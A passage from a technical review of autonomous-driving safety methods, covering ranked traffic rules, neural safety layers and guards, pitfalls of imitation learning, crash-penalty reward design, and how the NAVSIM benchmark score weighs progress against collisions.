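Halder and colleagues rank progress above not crossing the line, so the car can pass a broken-down van. With the opposite ranking, it could wait behind the van for hours. But under the German court decisions that Zin and colleagues collected, a driver must not cross the line to pass a vehicle that has stopped to turn left and is waiting for oncoming traffic. If the van were waiting to turn, a car following Halder and colleagues' ranking would break the law. Another of the rules allows crossing "only in exceptional cases". Neither ranking works for both vans, so the rule needs a further condition, such as "the van is not going to move", and the car has to predict whether that is true.

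Rankings can also leave some pairs of rules unordered. *PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026) gives the example of the left and right lane boundaries, neither of which matters more. With a partial order like this, the designer doesn't have to invent priorities but still has to supply the important ones. Mehdipour and colleagues found no consensus on how, or to what extent, automated vehicles should follow ranked rules.

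### Rules as a reward

Robustness is a number, so a developer can use it as a reward. Huang and colleagues did this with three German motorway rules. They kept a conventional planner that looks two seconds ahead and trained a network, called a critic, to estimate how much reward would follow from each position. The planner then gave more weight to positions with higher estimates. The researchers used 100 recorded motorway scenes and added a no-overtaking sign to each, past which the car had to be in the right-hand lane.

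Without the critic, the planner's score for being in the left lane dropped about 50 metres before the sign, where its sign detection began. The critic's rating began to fall at about 70 metres, and earlier still for cars further to the left, which need more time to move over. The evidence consists of rating maps and training curves, with no count of the violations that the critic prevented. The critic's predictions were also unstable for the rule against driving faster than traffic on the left, which depends on several other vehicles. Huang and colleagues ranked the three rules but trained on each one separately, so training never involved a conflict between them.

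Because the 20-metre rule must always hold, its robustness over the whole drive can't rise above −10 once the gap has fallen to 10 metres, however well the car drives afterwards. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues note that a score for a whole drive reveals little before the drive ends, and they prefer formulas that cover a few seconds at a time. They combine these with a reward machine, a small program that keeps track of which stage of a task the car has reached. The cut-in exception also requires this kind of memory, because the current positions of two cars don't show whether one cut in two seconds ago.

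### Rules as a layer of the network

Wong and colleagues build the rules into the network. The network outputs a command, and a final layer changes it as little as possible to satisfy each rule in turn. The layer applies the most important rule last, so no other rule can undo its correction. For the stopped van, the lane rule might limit steering to 0.1 on some scale, while avoiding the van requires at least 0.3. An output of 0.2 becomes 0.1 after the lane rule and 0.3 after the collision rule, and the car goes around the van. In the opposite order, it would end at 0.1 and the car would hit the van. A layer that tried to satisfy both rules at once would have no solution.

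They tested this in a simulator where the car had to avoid obstacles using camera images.

| Method | Drives without a collision | Time out of lane |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 15% | 2% |
| BarrierNet, both rules at once | 0% | 0% |
| BarrierNet, no lane rule | 100% | 29% |
| DFBNet, both rules at once | 100% | 38% |
| PoSafeNet, one fixed order | 100% | 37% |
| PoSafeNet, mixture of orders | 100% | 20% |

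BarrierNet, an earlier safety layer, stayed in lane and hit something every time. Ranking the rules prevented the collisions, but so did dropping the lane rule, and DFBNet, another earlier layer, avoided every collision with both rules in place. The advantage of the ranked version is that it can spend less time out of lane, though only the mixture did so. Wong and colleagues prove that their layer follows the ranking under certain geometric conditions. The driving task may not meet those conditions, so the safety claim for that task rests only on the experiment.

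### Rules as a guard

The third approach, like the switch based on RSS, checks the output of a trained network. *SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a model that describes its next action in words. Its rules, such as "a red light means stop", have weights learned from data. If two descriptions of a scene differ only in whether they satisfy a rule with weight $w$, the one that satisfies it is $e^w$ times as probable. The rules can therefore tolerate exceptions, but other evidence can outweigh a rule with a low weight.

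*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) sets firm limits on a driving network's commands, using a guard with five rules. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. Each rule converts the scene into a limit on throttle, braking or steering. The obstacle rule, for instance, uses an RSS-style stopping distance. If the network's command exceeds a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest command that doesn't. If several limits apply, the guard applies the strictest.

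They attached the guard to TFv6, a leading driving network, and tested it on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, one with familiar objects and the other with unfamiliar ones.

| Measure | Network alone | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed cleanly, familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Routes completed cleanly, unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Pedestrian collisions, unfamiliar | 6.3% | 3.0% |
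| Vehicle collisions, unfamiliar | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly, unfamiliar | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The guard needed no retraining and was most useful where the network's training had helped least. It prevented about half of the pedestrian collisions, but it also slowed the car, which ran out of time more often. The benchmark's overall driving score on unfamiliar routes rose only from 79.5 to 80.0, because the score penalises stalled cars and crashes similarly.

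Like the RSS switch, the guard depends on accurate perception. It also can't plan. When the network steered into the oncoming lane in one test, no permitted command was left, and the guard stopped the car there. If the car came up behind a broken-down van, the guard could prevent a collision, but the network would have to find a way round.

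## Copying human drivers

Imitation learning treats whatever good drivers did in the recorded data as safe driving, so no one has to write a rule for it. This is useful because few drivers could write down the rules they follow, for example when getting past a broken-down van. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), the method's main attraction is that showing the behaviour is often simple, while designing a reward that produces it can be hard. The policy can also pick up habits that no traffic code mentions, such as how early to ease off behind a cyclist.

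### What the loss measures

In behaviour cloning, a lot depends on how the developer measures the mismatch between the network's output and the recorded driver's action. Du (2022), in *Learning from Demonstrations of Critical Driving Behaviours Using Driver's Risk Field*, starts from a common choice, the sum of the absolute differences:

$$L=|x-x^*|+|y-y^*|+|\theta-\theta^*|$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the position that the network chooses, $\theta$ is the direction the car faces, and the starred values are the recorded driver's.

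Suppose the recorded driver passed a parked lorry with 40 centimetres to spare. A network path half a metre further out enters an empty lane and causes no collision, while one half a metre further in hits the lorry. The loss is 0.5 in both cases because the formula includes the driver's position but not the lorry's.

Averaging over the whole dataset also gives rare events very little weight. If 100 examples in a dataset of 26 million show a child running into the road, errors of five metres on all 100 would raise a network's average loss by about a fiftieth of a millimetre. Following the centre of the lane slightly better on ordinary roads could lower the average loss by more than that.

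Another problem arises when good drivers handle the same situation differently. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the single path with the smallest average squared error goes straight into the obstacle. Many robotics researchers now use generative models, which can represent several strategies at once. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) notes that this ability is the usual reason for choosing them.

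### How errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on how much a policy's small errors can cost once they carry it away from the recorded states. Let a drive consist of $T$ decisions, each of which can cost between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the policy's average chance of a mistake in the states that the expert visits. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

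$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake and, in the worst case, one mistake spoils every decision after it, up to $T$ of them. For a policy that makes ten decisions a second and one mistake per 10,000 decisions, one minute of driving gives $T=600$. If mistakes had no after-effects, the expected number in that minute would be 0.06, but the bound is 36. Over ten minutes, the expected number would be 0.6 and the bound 3,600.

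Some problems reach the bound, but driving is usually more forgiving, since a car that drifts five centimetres can steer back. Foster and colleagues also showed that, even in the worst case, the extra cost need only grow in proportion to $T$ if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the network can represent the expert, and the training loss is based on the probability that the network gives to the expert's action.

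That result suits choices from a list, such as the next word in a sentence. A steering angle can take any value, so a network will almost never match the expert's exactly. For such actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that errors can grow exponentially, even if the expert drives smoothly and the vehicle naturally settles after a disturbance. At ten steps a second, a one-centimetre error that grows by 10 per cent at each step would reach about 1.17 metres after five seconds.

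Simchowitz and colleagues' proof uses two imaginary vehicles, each with its own expert. Each expert's steering keeps one vehicle stable but destabilises the other, and the recordings are too few to show which vehicle the network is in. A network that did nothing would stay stable but wouldn't imitate either expert. This is again a worst case, and in Foster and colleagues' experiment with a simulated walking robot, which also has continuous actions, longer runs did not make the copy relatively worse. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path, but careful drivers keep close to that path.

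### Asking the expert again

The best-known remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat.

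The dataset gradually fills up with the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, and the expert's answers show the way out. The guarantee improves to

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the error rate over the states that the policies reached in all $N$ rounds, $u$ is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. If the expert can repair any mistake at the cost of five bad decisions, the main term for the one-minute drive is 0.3 instead of 36, assuming the same error rate. The guarantee is much weaker where mistakes are beyond repair. For a car five metres from a wall at 20 m/s, the expert has no good answer to give.

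Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game. On a road, step 2 of DAgger means letting a half-trained network drive into dangerous situations. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* that most remedies of this kind need an expert on call or repeated simulator runs, which are often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. Du avoids the live expert by letting the policy drive for several steps in simulation and then training it to return to the recorded path. This is cheaper, but the recorded path may no longer be the right one. For example, a car that has drifted alongside a cyclist should perhaps drop back before returning to its lane.

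*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proved that two simpler practices can also prevent errors from growing exponentially. One is to have the network output several actions and carry them all out before using a new observation. This works if the system settles down by itself, as it roughly does when a low-level controller steers towards set positions. It suits a robot arm better than a car in traffic, since a car at 20 m/s covers 20 metres during a one-second sequence and can't react if the car ahead brakes. The other is to randomly disturb the expert's actions during recording so that the data include corrections, but on a public road this would mean jolting the steering wheel while someone is driving. The researchers tested both practices on simulated robots.

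### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A network trained on recordings of good driving can still learn to drive badly. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can accurately predict braking in the recordings from the light alone. But when the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better, because it has to learn to brake for pedestrians.

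Recordings of human driving contain many misleading cues. The most common is past motion, because drivers are usually doing the same thing they were doing a tenth of a second earlier. If a driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, a network that repeats the driver's previous choice ten times a second is wrong on only two of the 600 frames, when the braking starts and when it ends. It is right 99.7 per cent of the time without any view of the road. When the network drives, however, the previous choice is its own, so if it starts out not braking, it never brakes. Researchers call this the copycat problem. In the related inertia problem, a network that receives the car's speed learns that stationary cars stay stationary, and fails to set off.

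De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's past path.

| | With past path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting new recordings (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network with more information drove worse, even though it had a lower error on recordings it hadn't seen, which is the usual check of a trained network. The collision counts varied widely, so their exact ratio means little, but the check clearly ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

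De Haan and colleagues propose training a network with random parts of its input hidden, then finding out which parts it should use by letting it drive or by asking an expert about situations where versions that use different parts disagree. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that they showed this in simplified settings, with the misleading cue added on purpose. A camera image doesn't come divided into causes and distractions. DAgger can also help. When the policy fails to brake with the light off, the expert answers "brake", and the light stops being a reliable cue.

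Some researchers attribute these failures to distribution shift and deny that causes have much to do with them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that the choice of name makes little practical difference, because each known case has needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. In one robot-control case it analyses, copying part of the input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of extra data would remove the shortcut.

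### ChauffeurNet

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), a paper from Waymo, thoroughly tested how far imitation alone could go. The researchers trained a network on about 26 million examples, equal to 60 days of continuous driving by experts. Separate software turned the sensor data into a picture of the scene from above, with the road, the traffic lights, and other road users shown as boxes. The network then output the car's path for the next two seconds. To discourage the network from copying the car's past path, the researchers hid that path in half of the examples.

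The network trained only to imitate handled stop signs, red lights and lane-following well. But it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them, and it couldn't recover once it was off course. One reason, according to Waymo's *Learning to Drive*, is that the company doesn't want its expert drivers to mount kerbs or nearly hit people just to show a network how to recover.

The researchers therefore made up the missing examples. They took a recorded path, moved its middle point by up to half a metre and turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, then fitted a smooth curve back to the original end point. From these examples the network could learn to return to its lane. Some of the altered paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, and the researchers kept them, with extra losses to penalise such driving. The collision loss is

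$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B(x,y)\,O(x,y)$$

for a picture $W$ pixels wide and $H$ high. $B(x,y)$ is the network's estimate of the probability that its own car will cover a pixel, and $O(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. This loss does distinguish the half metre towards the lorry from the half metre away from it. On the original recordings it would soon have had no effect, since a network that stays near the expert's path hits nothing. The altered paths kept it useful throughout training.

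An altered path that ends in a crash is also a bad example to copy. In the final version, the researchers switched off the imitation losses for a random half of the examples, so only the other losses applied to those. They compared five versions, using 20 simulated scenarios for each test.

| Version | Hit the parked car | Recovered when off course |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | about half | none |
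| With altered paths | about half | at least half |
| With altered paths and extra losses | about half | at least half |
| The same, with less weight on imitation | about half | all |
| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | 10% | all |

Training on altered paths taught the model some recovery, but it avoided the parked car only when training also included the extra losses and gave imitation less weight. The final version drove far better than the pure imitator, but it was not better at everything. Behind a slow car, it sometimes tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. On ordinary recordings, its paths were also further from the experts' than the pure imitator's were.

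Bansal and colleagues also checked whether the network responded to the right causes. When they deleted a stop sign from the picture, the car no longer stopped, and when they deleted the vehicles ahead, it drove on. Waymo ran the network in a real car on a private test track, but the planner in its road vehicles at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning. Much of ChauffeurNet's improvement came from the added losses, which are small, crude, hand-written definitions of bad driving. For example, once the network predicts the car's position with high confidence, they penalize missing a pedestrian by a centimetre no more than missing by a metre.

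### Shortcuts in recent models

Driving networks have improved much since 2018, but researchers still find shortcuts when they look for them. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) introduces a network built for this purpose. It drives in the CARLA simulator and receives the exact position of every object, so errors in detecting objects can't explain its mistakes. It learned by copying a rule-based program, and it scored better than earlier learned planners on a standard benchmark. The researchers then moved, removed or turned objects one at a time and observed how the network's plan changed.

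The expert pulls out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the recordings a car that has begun to turn out always has a free road. When the researchers turned the car by 10 to 15 degrees with oncoming traffic present, the network's planned speed jumped to normal driving speed. The network had learned to treat the car's heading as a sign that the road was clear. A human driver who started to pull out and saw a lorry coming would brake, but the expert never needed to, so the recordings contain no example of this.

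Other failures also came from the expert. The expert passed obstacles so closely that a small error in copying it caused a scrape. It also changed lanes along much the same curve every time, and when the network started closer to an obstacle, it planned that same curve straight through the obstacle. After a collision, the network often kept accelerating because the training data didn't show what to do next. Giving the network its own speed as an input might have helped it brake properly, but in early trials this made its driving worse, which the researchers attribute to causal confusion. Planners for real camera data have a similar weakness. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tries to reduce it by having one part of the network plan without information about the car's own motion.

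*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) extends the search to seven learned models. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues later tested their guard on this benchmark of paired routes.

| Model | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39% | 31% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36% | 28% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52% | 46% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 71% | 57% |
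| SimLingo | One camera | 79% | 55% |
| TransFuser++ | Cameras and lidar | 79% | 61% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85% | 58% |
| Rule-based expert | Exact object positions | 97% | 95% |

On average, the learned models succeeded 23 per cent less often in the new situations. The expert's success rate fell very little, but the comparison favours the expert because the researchers had extended its rules to cover those situations.

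The details suggest that the models had learned to recognise particular scenes rather than to check whether the road ahead was clear. At roadworks, PlanT 2.0 relied on the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, its score fell from 100 to 0. TransFuser++ failed completely when they removed the sign. When they put a wall across the road, usually printed with a photograph of a road, the score of every model they examined closely fell from nearly 100 to 0, including the one with lidar. SimLingo hit people walking along its lane in 87 per cent of cases. Stopping would have prevented many of these crashes, but the training data rarely showed the expert stopping to wait at a blocked road, and the models tended to continue along the lane.

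Some of what the models learned did transfer. They mostly ignored irrelevant objects and usually slowed for unfamiliar things crossing the road, particularly animals with long, human-like legs. CARLA has few objects and scenes, which makes shortcuts easier to learn than they would be from real traffic. More varied recordings should therefore help with the cones, but less with the heading, because careful drivers everywhere pull out only when the road looks clear.

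### How safe are the recorded drivers?

A model that copies human drivers perfectly will drive only as well as they do. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* measured how well people kept the three-second rule in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of more than 100,000 twenty-second recordings from six US cities. Once a second, the researchers drew a line ahead of each vehicle, as long as the distance it would cover in three seconds. The driver scored 1 if the line met no other vehicle, and otherwise scored the gap divided by the length of the line. The follower in the two-car scene, 10 metres behind at 20 m/s, would score 10/60, or 0.17. The researchers left out vehicles slower than 5 km/h and ignored crossing traffic.

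They then averaged each driver's scores over a recording, which gave 14.3 million data points. The mean was 0.867. More than half of the drivers followed the rule strictly, nearly 80 per cent scored at least 0.75, and few scored below 0.4.

The first of these figures makes people look more careful than they are, because a driver with nobody ahead also scores 1. But the three-second rule is demanding. A score of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 2.25 seconds, which satisfies the British advice of two seconds. Whether the recorded drivers are mostly careful or often too close depends partly on which country's rule the developer applies.

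The number of drivers with the worst scores, those near zero, rose slightly, and the researchers traced this to errors in the dataset, mostly overlapping vehicle detections. A car recorded as partly occupying the same space as the one in front looks like extreme tailgating. A network trained on the same recordings would receive these errors as examples of expert driving.

Drivers kept to speed limits more closely, with a mean score of 0.967 and more than 60 per cent strictly within the limit. Scores below 0.75, which mean driving at least a third over the limit, were rare. The analysis left out vehicles below 80 per cent of the limit to exclude queues and parked cars, but this also removed drivers going slowly out of caution.

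Human driving differs from one recording to another. *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations* (2024) lists a gap of 30 metres for the training part of one dataset, Argoverse 2, and 21 metres for the part developers keep for checking, at almost the same speed. A network that faithfully copied the first group could seem overcautious compared with the second. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from Chinese junctions, labels vehicles that run red lights or cross solid lines, and notes that cyclists and pedestrians there often break the rules. It also counts crossing the stop line on yellow as a violation, even though a driver who is too close to stop may have no better choice.

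With labels like these, a developer could remove bad driving before training, but filtering can also remove examples of drivers recovering from unsafe situations. When another car cuts in and the driver drops back, the recording begins with a gap that is far too short, so a simple filter would discard it as tailgating. The more strictly a developer selects for drives in which nothing went wrong, the fewer recoveries are left to learn from.

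### Lapses, habits and reasons

A network trained to imitate human drivers can drive more steadily than they do. If one driver in a thousand brakes late because of a phone distraction, the network mostly learns from the other 999. Habits that drivers share don't cancel out this way. If exactly half of the drivers in the Waymo data scored 1, the rest averaged about 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of 44 metres at 20 m/s. A network that copied those drivers well would also keep a 44-metre gap, and more recordings of the same traffic would only make it keep that gap more consistently.

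Recordings also omit the driver's reasons. Waymo considers it critical to know why an expert acted and what they were reacting to. A driver may stay 44 metres back because the road is wet, because a lorry blocks the view, or out of habit, and only in the first two cases should the gap change when the conditions do. With plain imitation, the network is trained only on the distance and must infer the reason. Developers can try to infer a reward that would explain the driving, or add recordings of driving to avoid.

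## Rewards and benchmark scores

A reward function scores any action the policy takes, including actions that no recorded driver took. A policy trained on rewards can practise stopping at a blocked road, or learn in simulation that a gap was too small. However, the designer's penalty for a crash and reward for making progress determine how much danger is worth accepting.

### The size of the crash penalty

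Suppose a car earns one point for every kilometre it drives and loses $C$ points when it crashes. If it drives $D$ kilometres between crashes on average, it earns $D-C$ points over that distance. A parked car earns nothing, so driving scores better than parking whenever $D>C$.

If a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 5 points per crash, a car that crashes every 6 kilometres scores higher than a parked one. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about one police-reported crash every 400,000 kilometres. The penalty would have to be 400,000 points for a parked car to outscore every car that crashes more often than that.

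A penalty that large makes learning difficult. An untrained network may crash within the first kilometre, and the quickest way to raise its score is to stop moving, after which it gets no more driving experience. Even a network that drives as well as people would learn erratically. If each training step uses 1,000 kilometres of driving, about 399 steps in 400 will average 1 point per kilometre, and the one with a crash will average about −399. That one step can undo much of what the network learned from the others.

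Researchers who work in simulation can use a small penalty for crashes. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a simulated car gets 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each time it hits something or leaves the road, but may then continue. A car that collides once and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, which is more than it would get for never setting off.

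### Rewards in published research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of the papers, they could compare the score of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher score.

They also calculated how often a car could crash before parking became the better choice. Even under the strictest reward, driving would still score higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the papers was about a racing game, where road standards don't apply. The calculation also gives early and late rewards equal weight, whereas nearly all the papers gave later rewards less weight during training. A factor of 2,000 still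 leaves a wide margin for such differences.

Knox and colleagues argue that the penalty needed to discourage crashes grows as the policy improves, so a small fixed penalty eventually becomes too lenient. Because a large penalty could teach an untrained policy to stay parked, they suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead draws part of the penalty at random for each simulated drive, between 0 and 3 points, and gives the network that value as an input. One network can then learn to drive under many penalties, but someone still has to choose the value to use on the road.

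At least 13 of the 19 papers also rewarded behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, helps because arrivals and crashes are too infrequent to guide learning by themselves. It can also discourage good driving. One paper penalised lane changes, so a car would lose reward for moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every moment without a collision, which a parked car can collect indefinitely. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but Knox and colleagues closely studied eight papers with shaped rewards and found that none discussed such a guarantee.

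All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward until they were satisfied with how the policy drove. Weights chosen this way suit one algorithm and one length of training, and nobody knows what behavior they will encourage if either changes.

### The PDM score

Many researchers now use a ready-made score from the NAVSIM benchmark. *NAVSIM* (2024) took it from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that uses the same score to choose between its own plans. For each four-second plan, the benchmark calculates

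$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | Whether the ego vehicle causes a collision | 1 if not, 0.5 for hitting a static object, 0 for hitting a road user |
| DAC, drivable-area compliance | Whether it stays on the drivable surface | 1 or 0 |
| EP, ego progress | Distance along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
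| TTC, time-to-collision | Whether TTC stays above a threshold throughout | 1 or 0 |
| C, comfort | Whether acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 1 or 0 |

The first two terms multiply the rest, so hitting a cyclist or leaving the road reduces the score to zero. A drive with progress of 0.8 and full marks on every other term scores $(4+5+2)/12$, or 0.92. By the formula alone, a car that stands still without causing a collision scores $(0+5+2)/12$, or 0.58.

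The benchmark discards low progress scores where the rule-based planner could safely have covered less than 5 metres, so a car waiting in a queue loses no points for staying still. The score of 0.58 applies to a car that stays still on a clear road.

The same comparison between driving and parking shows how much risk the formula tolerates. Suppose a stationary car can either wait, for 0.58, or set off with a probability $q$ of hitting another vehicle. Setting off has the higher expected score if

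$$(1-q)\times\frac{11}{12}>\frac{7}{12},\qquad\text{so}\qquad q<\frac{4}{11}$$

That is a 36 per cent chance of a collision in each four-second plan, or one collision every 11 seconds. This matters little if researchers use the score only to compare planners that rarely collide, but it matters more if they use it as a reward, because training then depends on how the score weighs progress against collisions.

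### What people score

Recorded human drivers average 94.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM's standard test. They score 100 for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) still lists the 94.8 average as the human reference in October 2026.

The perfect marks come from how the benchmark selects its scenes. NAVSIM excludes every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, partly to remove faulty annotations. A human who failed the collision, boundary or TTC check could score at most 0.58, so all of those drives are excluded. Before filtering, human drivers scored about 0.91.

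Progress is the only term on which human drivers score well below the maximum, and a planner can outscore them on it. DriveSuprim, one of the planners that Wang and colleagues compared, scored 93.5 overall, with 91.3 for progress and 98.6 for collisions. Its total is close to the human score, yet at least one in a hundred of its plans caused a collision. This isn't a crash rate, because a car on the road would replan before completing most of a four-second plan, but it is a difference in safety that the total doesn't reflect.

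*S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to averages. For UniAD, an older planner, this would give 79.3, but its actual score is 83.4. The benchmark scores each scene before averaging, so when a plan both leaves the road and hits something, the second failure can't lower a score that is already zero.

### The newer version

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of NAVSIM, which tests whether a planner can recover from its own errors. The planner first responds to a real recording. It then responds to artificial camera images showing the view from positions up to 2 metres to either side of where the human driver ended up, and at different distances along the road. The images nearest to where its first plan would have taken the car count most. The benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages. Other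 vehicles now react to the ego vehicle.

The extended score also lowers the total when a car drives in the wrong direction or runs a red light, and it adds lane keeping and a second measure of comfort to the average. Progress now has 5 of the 16 points in that average instead of 5 of 12, so a stationary car with perfect marks for everything else gets 0.69 in each stage. Multiplying the scores from the two stages gives 0.47.

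The new version ignores a violation if the human driver also committed it in the same scene. This avoids penalising a car that briefly enters the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But it can also excuse a real mistake. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving is "not always a gold standard for safety".

Cautious driving scores well on the harder test. In March 2026, the planner SimScale had a progress score of about 70 in the first stage and an overall score of 53.2. LTF, an older imitation-based planner, scored 84 for progress but only 25.1 overall, largely because it left the road much more often. The rule-based planner, which received exact positions instead of camera images, had the best overall score, 56.6.

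### From a high score to good driving

The PDM score predicts closed-loop driving far better than distance from the human path. Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners in a simulator, with each driving for eight seconds. A single-stage score accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the closed-loop results, and a two-stage version for about 80 per cent. The planners were given exact positions, and the comparison left out traffic lights and lane keeping, so the figures may not apply to planners that drive from camera images.

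Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight camera-based methods with their scores on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark. The two rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation with Bench2Drive was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for the collision term. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little variation to correlate with the Bench2Drive scores. Bench2Drive's score also combines safety with progress, and hitting a pedestrian only halves it.

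Of the eight methods, SafeDrive had the best scores for collisions, boundaries and time to collision (TTC). It ranked third in NAVSIM but fifth in Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly, but their data make this doubtful. They used a version of Bench2Drive that reports speed separately, and the two methods that moved ahead of SafeDrive in Bench2Drive had both made less progress than it in NAVSIM.

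A correlation among existing planners may also weaken once developers train on the score. ReCogDrive and NoRD train on it, according to *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026). Qwen-Drive changes the weights for progress, time to collision and comfort to 6, 4 and 2, and adds a reward for staying near the recorded path. *SafeAlign-VLA* (Tian, Lian and colleagues, 2026) uses the score to choose a replacement trajectory for the planner to imitate when the recorded one was risky.

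### Layered rewards

A score that falls to zero after any violation gives a learner little information. Many driving networks now train by proposing several trajectories for one scene and making those with above-average rewards more likely. If every proposal breaks a rule, they all score zero, and the network can't learn that clipping a kerb at the last moment was better than driving into a pedestrian. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that this makes training unstable and proposes using constraints instead.

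Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, keep a single reward but give it two layers. Let $F$ be 1 if a trajectory passes NAVSIM's collision, boundary and TTC checks, and 0 otherwise. $S$ is a score from 0 to 1 that rises with the safety margins and with the time before the first violation, and $P$ is progress. The reward is

$$R=2F+\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}F\right)S+\tfrac{1}{4}FP$$

An unsafe trajectory scores between 0 and 1 and a safe one between 2 and 2.75, so progress cannot make up for a failed check, much as in a ranking of traffic rules. If all of a network's proposals fail, it can still learn which one failed least.

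The guarantee applies to single trajectories, and a policy that risks failure still faces a trade-off. A safe drive with $S=0.8$ and $P=0.8$ scores 2.6, and a stationary car with perfect margins scores 2.5. If a failed attempt scores 0.5, setting off has the higher expected score when the chance of failure is below about 5 per cent. The layered reward is much stricter than the PDM score, under which the limit was 36 per cent, but a policy that failed one plan in twenty would still be far from safe.

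| | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained by imitation | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| After RefineDrive training | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 91.7 |

The trained network stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but its collision score hardly changed. Part of the improvement came from an earlier stage in which Sun and colleagues showed the network its own failed trajectories with corrections.

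### Projection on to safe actions

Another way to avoid a trade-off is to keep safety out of the sum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) notes that penalties can still permit violations, particularly early in training or after a distribution shift.

A small example shows why. Suppose an expert steers at 0.5 on some scale, but only values up to 0.3 are safe. A designer who adds a penalty with weight $w$ might minimise

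$$(u-0.5)^2+w\,(u-0.3)^2$$

for steering values $u$ above 0.3. The best value is $(0.5+0.3w)/(1+w)$, which is 0.4 for a weight of 1 and 0.32 for a weight of 9. However large the weight, the result stays slightly above the limit.

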